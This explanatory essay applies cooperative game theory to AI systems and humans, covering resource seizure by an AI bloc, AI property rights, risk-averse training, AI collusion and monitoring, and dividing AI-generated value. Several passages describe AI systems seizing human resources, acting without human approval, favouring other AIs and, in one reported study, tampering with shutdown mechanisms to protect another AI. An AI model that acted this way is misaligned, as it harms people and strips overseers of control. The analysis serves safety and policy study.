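Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AI systems acting together make 100 without humans, and humans hold resources worth 20, such as land and power stations. Cooperation between the AI systems and humans adds 5, for a total of 125. The AI systems could also seize the humans' resources, but would lose 3 doing so.

The AI bloc can secure 117 by itself by keeping its own 100, seizing the humans' 20 and losing 3 in the fight. In the core, humans therefore get at most 8, which is the 5 that cooperation adds plus the 3 that the bloc saves by not fighting. A division in the core could also leave humans with nothing, because they would have nothing left after a seizure. Worst-case values often make a group look weaker than it is, because they can include threats that others would lose by carrying out. Here the bloc would gain 17 from the seizure, so humans have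 to take the threat seriously.

If seizure uses up more than 20, it leaves the bloc worse off, so the bloc can secure only 100. Humans can then keep their 20, and every core division gives them between 20 and 25. Making humans more useful helps them less than making seizure unprofitable. If cooperation added 10 instead of 5 and seizure still used up 3, the most humans could get would rise from 8 to 13, but they might still get nothing.

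#### Two AI systems instead of one bloc

Now suppose two AI systems, X and Y, make 50 each. Seizure needs both of them and again uses up 3. Either system can shield the humans from the other, so that system and the humans can together secure 50 + 20 = 70. Cooperation adds its 5 only if all three take part.

This game has an empty core. X and Y together must receive at least 117, and each of the other pairs at least 70. These amounts total 257 and count each player twice, so the three together would need at least 128.5, but they have only 125.

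Whoever is left out can therefore always tempt a partner away. If X and Y plan a seizure and expect 58.5 each, the humans can offer X 60 for protection and keep 10. Y, left with only 50, can then offer X 62 to rejoin the plot and keep 55. The humans can respond by offering Y 57 and keeping 13. The offers stop only when two of the three make an agreement they can't break, so the outcome depends on who can commit first.

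The table shows what humans receive in the core at different costs of seizure.

| Cost of seizure | One united bloc | Two separate AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 8 | No stable division |
| 10 | 0 to 15 | 15 |
| More than 20 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |

Competition between AI systems helps humans most in the middle row, where seizure has a cost of 10. Seizure is still profitable there, but the only stable division gives X and Y 55 each and humans 15.

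### Does comparative advantage protect humans?

According to the economist David Ricardo's theory of *comparative advantage*, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Some people conclude that AI systems will always have a reason to trade with humans instead of harming them.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* tests this idea with a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 instead of 20.

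Both sides gain from the trade, but the AI could make 500 videos with the energy that the person used for one. Trade saves the AI 10 joules per video, while taking the person's energy would give it 10,000. If the AI cares only about its average gain, and would lose only the trade if it failed, it should try to take the energy whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, so each country could refuse a bad deal and live on what it produced. Horses never had that choice, and when cars replaced them, their owners could send them to the glue factory. Comparative advantage therefore explains the 5 that cooperation adds in the example, but it does not guarantee that humans keep the 20 they already hold.

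Defenders of the argument can reply that seizing a country's wealth often destroys much of it, because much of that wealth lies in people and infrastructure, and war damages both. They can also reply that a large difference in power doesn't rule out trade. The main reason people can't trade with ants is that ants can't understand or keep an agreement, but humans and AI systems can negotiate in ordinary language. This reply works as long as seizure would destroy much of what the AI systems want. It is weaker if they mainly want land and energy, which they could use without the people who live there.

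### Giving AI systems something to lose

In the example, the bloc has 100 without fighting and 117 after a successful seizure. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, trying is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above 100/117, or about 85%. But this assumes the AI systems keep the 100 they make. If the law gives all of it to their owners, the systems have nothing to lose, and even a small chance of success may be worth taking.

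#### Contract and property rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law creates this danger. AI systems are property, so a company that finds that its AI has different goals will want to reprogram it or shut it down. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to strike first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to disable the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

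Threatening such an AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, since humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. Such a right also helps one side only at the other's expense.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AI systems agreed not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce many smaller deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. The gains from these deals would accumulate, and a war would end the trade that produces them.

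Whether future trade outweighs a seizure depends on what the bloc would seize. Suppose cooperation adds 5 every year, the bloc gets half of it, and the humans' resources are a stock worth 20 that the bloc can use only once. After seven years the bloc has earned 17.5 from trade, more than the 17 it would have gained by seizing the stock. But if the resources yield 20 every year, seizure beats trade every year, and a patient bloc has even more reason to attack.

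Property rights could also make AI systems rich enough to seize the rest later. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still break out in many ways. They see these rights as a foundation for further legal duties on AI systems.

The example with X and Y suggests another argument for their proposal. A court would enforce X's contract to protect the humans, but not a contract between X and Y to rob them. As long as courts have real power over AI systems, contract rights make it easier for X to commit to the humans than to Y.

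#### Training AI systems to avoid risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. One of its examples uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility never exceeds 1, so controlling the universe is worth barely more to the AI than having $500.

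Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if 0.51 × u(x) is greater than 0.50, where u(x) is the utility of x dollars and a successful rebellion has a utility of 1. A payment of $394 is enough, which is about 10 cents a day as a steady wage. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted humans completely.

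An AI's risk aversion should be neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, the AI would rather take a near-certain chance to steal $10 than wait for a larger payment that might not come. An AI with 10,000 times less risk aversion than the one in the example would need about $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for very capable work. The paper recommends paying every running copy of an AI, because one copy may not care what another receives.

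Such payments work only if the AI thinks that humans are more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed. Joining a bloc can make a successful rebellion the more likely of the two. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success alone and a 95% chance with others, and is 90% sure that humans will pay. A payment of about $41 would stop it from rebelling alone, but no payment would keep it out of the bloc. In the main example, seizure always succeeds, so risk aversion wouldn't raise the humans' share.

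*Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that the method would fail with AI systems that are nearly certain of success. But it argues that weaker systems will probably come first, and that humans could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. If one of these systems revealed a plot, that might also break up a bloc before it was strong enough to win.

### Can diversity prevent collusion?

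Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long written about AI safety, thinks developers can stop AI systems from uniting against humans. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes an organization in which some AI systems propose plans and others look for flaws in them. Humans choose a plan, specialized systems carry it out in small steps, and other systems check the results.

He lists several conditions that make collusion harder:

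- It needs many participants.
- A single defector can ruin it.
- The participants have different histories and opposing objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few channels.
- Each faces a single decision and sees little of what the others do.
- They don't share knowledge of their situation.

Having many participants protects much less against a plot if they are all alike. Suppose a plot needs 20 AI systems to stay silent, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they choose independently, all 20 stay silent only about 12% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 90%. For a similar reason, Anderson recommends monitoring an AI system with a model from a different family. As of late August 2026, he knew of no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had tried to report or stop it.

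Critics reply that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate whenever they could all gain by it. They might not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Systems with different goals could still cooperate. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples could both gain by dividing the humans' resources. Their goals would have to be almost exactly opposed for neither to gain from such a deal.

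This criticism overstates Drexler's claim, which is only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion. An AI that checks another's work doesn't need opposing goals to report a fault if the reward for reporting it is larger than what it would gain by colluding. The humans' offer of 60 to X works the same way.

Companies may not want such arrangements. Drexler points out that competing proposals and independent critics also improve the quality of answers, which gives developers another reason to use them. But agents in 2026 often work together for hours on shared files and message boards, with the free communication and repeated contact he warns about.

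### Losing control without an alliance

Humans could also lose control of AI systems that have no agreement with one another. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or switch themselves off. The paper calls an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the other agents are off.

In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each thinks that its own campaign will probably make money and that the other will probably lose money. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes. With the other campaign off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. When both campaigns are possible, they expect the following profits, with agent 1's estimate first:

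| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.41 and 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.40 |

Agent 1 expects a better result if it launches, whether or not agent 2 does. Given that agent 1 will launch, agent 2 expects a better result from launching too. If either agent waits, the manager might run only the other's campaign. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

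Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but even a small departure from that can matter. With the same uncertainty as in the example, an agent waits for approval if it expects a profit of at most 0.5. If it expects 0.40 from its own action and an extra 0.15 from acting alongside another agent, the total of 0.55 leads it to act without approval.

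An earlier version of the paper describes a scenario in which two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act immediately, each gets 3. An AI that waits while the other acts gets 2 for its country, so each should act if it expects the other to. Waiting is also stable in this case, but only if each trusts the other to wait.

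These agents don't form a bloc. In both examples, they would gain from a binding agreement with each other to wait for human approval. Rules that prevent all agreements between AI systems could therefore block useful ones. The model doesn't allow the agents to communicate, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest studying communication and binding commitments next.

### Do AI systems favor one another?

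AI systems could form a bloc without liking each other, but they would do so more easily if they preferred AI partners to human ones. The evidence for such a preference is mixed.

Some of the evidence comes from older models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued the well-being of other AI agents above that of some humans. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how ten models ranked values such as honesty when their actions affected humans and when they affected AI systems. The more capable a model was, the more similar its two rankings tended to be.

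#### A taste for AI-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models usually chose the product with the AI-written description. In the published version, models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

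*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data to see whether models preferred their own writing. On products, they chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models seem to share a taste in prose rather than a loyalty to other AI systems. A person who asks a model to write an advertisement would benefit from the same bias. Laurito and colleagues warn that people who can't afford such help might in effect pay a tax on taking part in the market.

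#### Groups and labels

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and let them share out points. The agents favored their own group when the other group was also made up of AI agents. This bias disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human, but it could return if agents doubted that they were dealing with real people.

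This kind of favoritism may be shallow. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a meaningless group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favoritism when agents gave up nothing by sharing. When sharing meant giving something up, they mostly copied what they had seen their group do. Agents running on all fifteen models tested favored outsiders if their group had done so.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured how often 12 open models gave up their own answer for a wrong one that seven other participants agreed on. The models did this 13.3% of the time when the others had no label, 17.4% when the others were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% when the others were labeled as human. The difference between the human label and no label could be due to chance. Most of the labels' effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

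#### Helping other models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five current models would help or comfort other AI systems, for example by giving up places in a queue for computing time. All five did so in at least some situations. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse.

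An agent's label mattered more than its underlying model. In one test, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 when researchers labeled it as Claude, but only 15% of the time to another Claude labeled as GPT. An agent could therefore try to gain favor by claiming to belong to the favored model family.

Cassel and colleagues mainly compared AI recipients with each other, so their results don't show whether models prefer AI systems to humans. They cite two earlier studies that suggest different answers. In a 2024 study of trust games, most language-model agents sent less money to AI partners than to humans. In a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, all eight models tested tried to protect another AI from being shut down, sometimes by tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

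Models will therefore sometimes side with another AI against that AI's human operators, but there is little evidence that they are loyal to AI systems in general over people. There is better evidence of loyalty to a model family, which could produce several rival groups instead of one bloc. In the example with X and Y, such a division gives humans a chance to find an ally.

### Humans and AI systems against other humans

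Even AI systems that serve their owners faithfully could help those owners exclude everyone else. Suppose the humans in the example belong to two groups, each with resources worth 10, and the first group owns all the AI systems. It can combine its own 10 with the 100 that the AI systems make and seize the other group's 10, using up 3 in the process. This bloc secures 100 + 10 + 10 − 3 = 117, so the excluded group gets at most 8 of the 125, less than the 10 it started with.

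A bloc of AI systems and their owners may be easier to form than one made up only of AI systems, because the AI systems don't need goals of their own and the owners can provide data centers, legal protection and political influence. The bloc may not need force if its members can outbid everyone else for land and energy. Drexler argues that well-behaved AI would not guarantee safety, because the people who use it may be malicious or irresponsible.

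Contract rights for AI systems and risk-averse training would do little for the excluded group, since the owners make the decisions. The group's position would improve if its property were harder to seize, for example because courts and governments remained strong enough to protect it. It would also improve if the group had an AI system of its own, or if the owners were divided and one of them would protect the group for a price.

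## How should value made by humans and AI systems together be divided?

Suppose a worker can earn 40 alone, and the owner of an AI system can earn 30 without the worker. If the worker uses the system, the two earn 100 together, which is 30 more than the 70 they would earn apart. The Shapley value splits this gain equally, so the worker gets 55 and the owner gets 45.

### Who counts as a player?

This calculation has two players and treats the system as the owner's tool. If the system can refuse to work, it becomes a third player. The owner and the system can earn 30 together, but neither can earn anything without the other. The Shapley value then gives 50 to the worker and 25 each to the owner and the system. The worker gets 5 less and the owner 20 less than before, although everyone produces the same amount.

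The people whose work trained the system could also count as contributors. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, treat training data, base models, fine-tuning and prompts as separate contributions to what a generative AI system earns. If an association of authors also had to consent, the worker would get 47.5, and the owner, the system and the association would get 17.5 each. If n parties must all agree before the system can run, the worker gets 40 + 30/(n + 1), so each new party takes most of its share from the others whose agreement is required.

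Authors are in a much weaker position if they bargain separately. A system trained on the work of a million authors would be about as good without any one of them, so each author gets nothing in the core. If they bargain as a group, they can get up to 60 in the core.

Authors also need a right to refuse, because once a company has trained a system on their work, they can't withdraw it unless the law lets them. In a case against Anthropic, a US judge found in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. AP (2026) reported that another judge had approved a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers had filed claims for 91% of the books. The settlement compensates them for the pirated copies but does not make them players in dividing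 what the system earns later.

### What happens when the system improves?

Suppose the system improves until it can earn 80 alone and 125 with the worker, and its share goes to its owner. Working together now adds just 5, so the worker gets 42.5 and the owner 82.5. The total has risen by 25, but the worker's share has fallen by 12.5.

The worker could lose more if the system competes for the same customers. If this competition reduces what the worker can earn alone from 40 to 10, the worker's share falls to 27.5.

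Salib and Goldstein expect human labor to keep some value for longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. That would keep the worker's contribution above zero but wouldn't guarantee a decent income.

#### Owning what others need

Ownership affects these shares because it determines who can exclude whom. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) studies the hold-up problem among people who can't write a contract for every future situation. It assumes that they bargain after investing and that each receives their Shapley value.

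In one of their examples, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon would pay 240 to enjoy on a particular yacht. The yacht also needs a skipper, but skippers are easy to replace.

- If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. Each gets 80, which is less than the chef's training costs, so the chef doesn't learn.
- If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon get 120 each, so the chef learns.

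The skipper's bargaining power comes entirely from owning the yacht. Hart and Moore concluded that if an asset is useless to others without a particular person, that person should own it.

The same problem can arise with an AI system. Suppose the worker in the original example must spend 20 learning to use the system before the two can produce an extra 30 together. The worker would get only half of that gain, or 15, and so would not learn. A worker who owned a copy of the system would keep the full 30 and would learn. This is an argument for letting workers own the systems they depend on, although developers also need a reason to build them.

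#### Wages when AI can replace workers

Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, applied similar reasoning to wages. In their model, employees can quit and the company can dismiss them at any time before production, so either side can reopen negotiations. If the company has n employees, the i-th employee adds f_i to its output, and each could earn w₀ elsewhere, the wage is

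w = Σ i f_i / [n(n + 1)] + w₀/2.

Suppose a company earns nothing without workers, 60 with one and 100 with two, and the workers can earn nothing elsewhere. The Shapley value for each worker is (1 × 60 + 2 × 40)/6 = 23.3, and the company's is 53.3.

Stole and Zwiebel assumed that the company can't hire replacements before production, for example because training them takes time. A ready-trained AI system would remove the protection this gives workers. If the company can replace each worker for 10, it loses only 10 when one leaves. Each wage falls to (1 × 10 + 2 × 20/2)/6 = 5, and the company keeps 90. The company would gain 36.7 from having the replacements available, even if it never used them.

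The exact wages depend on how the company bargains. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, it negotiates with employees one after another. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, showed that this procedure actually favors employees near the front of the queue, because the company can partly offset their higher wages by paying later employees less. The wages equal the Shapley values if an employee who rejects an offer goes to the back of the queue.

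### Paying the people whose work trained the system

Paying authors and artists by contribution requires measuring what their work added. *Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, treats each source of training data as a player. A coalition's value is the performance of a model trained only on its members' data.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, adapted this to models that produce text or images. For an output x and a set of copyright owners S, they define

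v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)],

where p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on those owners' work would produce x, and p_∅(x) is the probability for a model trained without any of the owners' work. Each owner's royalty is proportional to its Shapley value, and owners with negative values get nothing.

Suppose one artist's work makes a certain painting four times as likely, another's makes it twice as likely, and both together make it four times as likely. If we measure value as the base-2 logarithm of each increase, the values are 2, 1 and 2. The Shapley values are then 1.5 and 0.5, so the first artist gets 75% of the royalties and the second gets 25%.

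Wang and colleagues also suggest counting the developer as a player without whom no coalition has any value. In this example, the developer would get 58%, and the two artists would get 33% and 8%. The developer would get more than half because the artists' work overlaps.

In tests with four famous painters, the method gave the largest share to the painter whose style an image most resembled. It did less well when the researchers took a model trained on four brands' logos and asked it for the logos of two other brands, Coca-Cola and DHL. The four brands received nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the shares always add up to 100%, so owners may split a full royalty for an output to which they contributed almost nothing.

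The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separately trained model for every combination of owners. Four owners require 16 models and 20 require more than a million. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend it for a handful of large owners, and acknowledge that an owner could raise its share by submitting copies. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) identifies outsiders' lack of access to the data and training of large models as another obstacle.

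#### When cheaper measurements go wrong

Methods such as TRAK and LoGra avoid retraining by estimating a text's influence from gradients, which show how training on that text would change the model.

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, showed how a company could reduce payments that are based on these estimates. They trained a small language model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as books whose authors had to be paid. An independent auditor would divide each payment among the 1,000 passages that most influenced an output. At first, the authors received 72 cents of every dollar.

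The researchers then trained the model further on the authors' books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. A text that a model predicts well produces small gradients, so the estimates shifted towards the free books. The authors' share fell to 26 cents under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra. Another model matched the output to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%.

The company would break no rule by doing this, but its model would get worse. The model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text fell from 68% to 48%. Extra training on the authors' books alone reduced accuracy to 61% and the authors' share to 65 cents under TRAK. The experiment shows a weakness in the payment rule, but a company with a large commercial model might not find it worth exploiting.

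Even honest estimates may be too noisy to use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, compared fixed fees with royalties for musicians. They recommend a royalty rate of

ρ = I / α,

limited to between 0 and 1. Here I measures how well the estimates track a musician's true contribution, and α measures how much the musician dislikes risk. If α is 2, the rate is 50% with perfect estimates and 5% when I is 0.1, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment.

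In a test with 22 music catalogs, the estimates were so noisy that fixed fees were best for nearly all the musicians. For six of them, one method's estimates tended to rise when the true contribution fell.

Fixed fees also have a drawback. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a platform that maximizes profit pays a musician only what the musician could earn elsewhere. That amount falls as AI-generated music replaces the musician's own, so the platform can pay less as its system improves.

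#### Schemes already in use

Most schemes in use don't measure what each work added to a model. The image library Shutterstock shares revenue from AI companies in proportion to how much content each contributor supplied, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026). PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported a median payment of $0.0069 per image. At that rate, a photographer with 1,000 images would have received about $7.

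Large publishers usually negotiate their own deals. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported one such multi-year agreement in November. However, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) observed in October that large deals seemed to be slowing down, while AI companies were starting to pay for content that appears in answers. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) likewise describes training as becoming a smaller part of the deals.

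Google is testing a scheme that pays publishers when their content contributes "significantly" to an AI-generated answer. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that publishers see a monthly amount but no explanation of how Google calculated it. They can leave the scheme at any time, but they can't check whether the amount is fair.

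The Internet Licensing Collective lets publishers bargain together. According to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), Yahoo pays the collective a single fee, tied to revenue, to use members' content in AI search. The collective divides the money based on how Yahoo uses each publisher's content. Deck (2026), quoting the same article, adds that content used only to check a fact may earn its publisher less.

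Paying for content used in answers is easier than paying for content used in training, because a search system can record which pages it retrieved. But paying only for content used in answers leaves out authors whose work shaped the model and never appears as a source.

#### Can payment speed up replacement?

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside AI-generated content. The AI learns from both, and either creator can leave and withdraw their data.

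Suppose staying on the platform costs the less popular creator 10 a month. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to price the creators' work so that this creator earns at least 10 from sales. If payments for data already cover the 10, the platform can raise that price until nobody buys the creator's work, and the creator will still stay.

In the model, the AI's quality and price are the same whether or not creators are paid for their data. Payment leaves both creators better off and raises the total gain, but consumers lose. Whether this outcome is good depends partly on whether creators value having an audience as well as an income.

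### What would be a fair division?

#### Payment by contribution

Paying by contribution rewards people for increasing the total, and the Shapley axioms make this idea precise. But the worker's share fell from 55 to 42.5 even though the worker was no less productive. Defenders of this division can reply that if the worker received more than 45, the owner would get less than the 80 the system could earn alone.

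The null-player axiom gives nothing to people who add nothing, such as children or people too ill to work. If AI systems could do every job as well and as cheaply as humans, people with only their labor to sell could also receive nothing, however much the systems earned.

#### Payment by ownership

On another view, people are entitled to whatever they get through fair purchases and voluntary agreements. The owner paid for the system and took the risk that it would fail. Any split that the worker and the owner freely accept would then be fair, whether or not it matched their Shapley values.

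Critics can ask whether the owner acquired the system fairly, since it may rely on public research and on the writing of people who received nothing for it. Calculating the Shapley value doesn't settle this, because whatever the system earns is assigned to its owner. A different distribution of ownership would change people's incomes under the same formula. If the worker held a tenth of the owner's company, the worker would get another 8.25 of the 125, or 50.75 in total.

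#### Payment by need or equal citizenship

A third view is that everyone should receive something, either because they need it or because they are equal members of society. Some supporters add that AI systems draw on language and knowledge that humanity built over centuries, and that nobody can divide this inheritance according to who contributed what.

Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. With a *dividend*, a government taxes AI profits or owns shares in AI companies and pays every citizen the same amount. Alaska already pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

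Suppose the example also includes a third person who can't work. If the owner had promised to give away half of any income above 50, the owner would give nothing at first, with an income of 45, but 16.25 after the system improves. A government could instead tax all incomes at 40% and share the revenue equally. After the improvement, the third person would get 16.7, the worker 42.2 and the owner 66.2. These are egalitarian Shapley values with a weight of 40% on the equal split.

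Opponents object that high taxes could discourage people from working or building AI systems, which would leave less to share. Any division that pays someone who adds nothing is also unstable. It lies outside the core, because the others could keep more by leaving that person out. A dividend therefore needs a tax that people can't easily escape, or enough people who think it is right to pay. De Clippel and Rozen's experiment gives some hope for the second, since impartial participants gave money to people who had added nothing.

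People who live on a dividend also have little bargaining power if the payments stop. Owning shares in AI companies would protect them better than a promise of payments, as long as courts enforced their ownership.

#### Claims of AI systems

When the system had to consent, its Shapley value was 25. That number reflects its power to refuse and doesn't show that it deserves the money or would benefit from it. A system might be able to refuse even if nothing could be good or bad for it, and a system that does have interests might have no way to refuse.

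No agreed test exists for whether an AI system has interests. Humans could still have practical reasons to pay a system that has none, such as giving it something to lose in a conflict. If a system does have interests, its owner's right to keep everything it earns becomes much harder to defend.

Salib and Goldstein argue that even people who care mainly about AI suffering should support contract and property rights for AI systems. With these rights, a system could pursue what is good for it without humans first having to work out what that is. But the right to trade would not help a system that had interests but no useful skills to sell, just as it would not help a person in the same position.

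Equal shares raise a different problem, because AI systems can be copied. If 1,000 copies of a system had interests and each counted as a citizen, the three people in the example would together get less than 0.4 of the 125. Counting all the copies as one would protect the humans' share, but each copy might be able to suffer separately. Dividing by need might work better if each copy needed very little.
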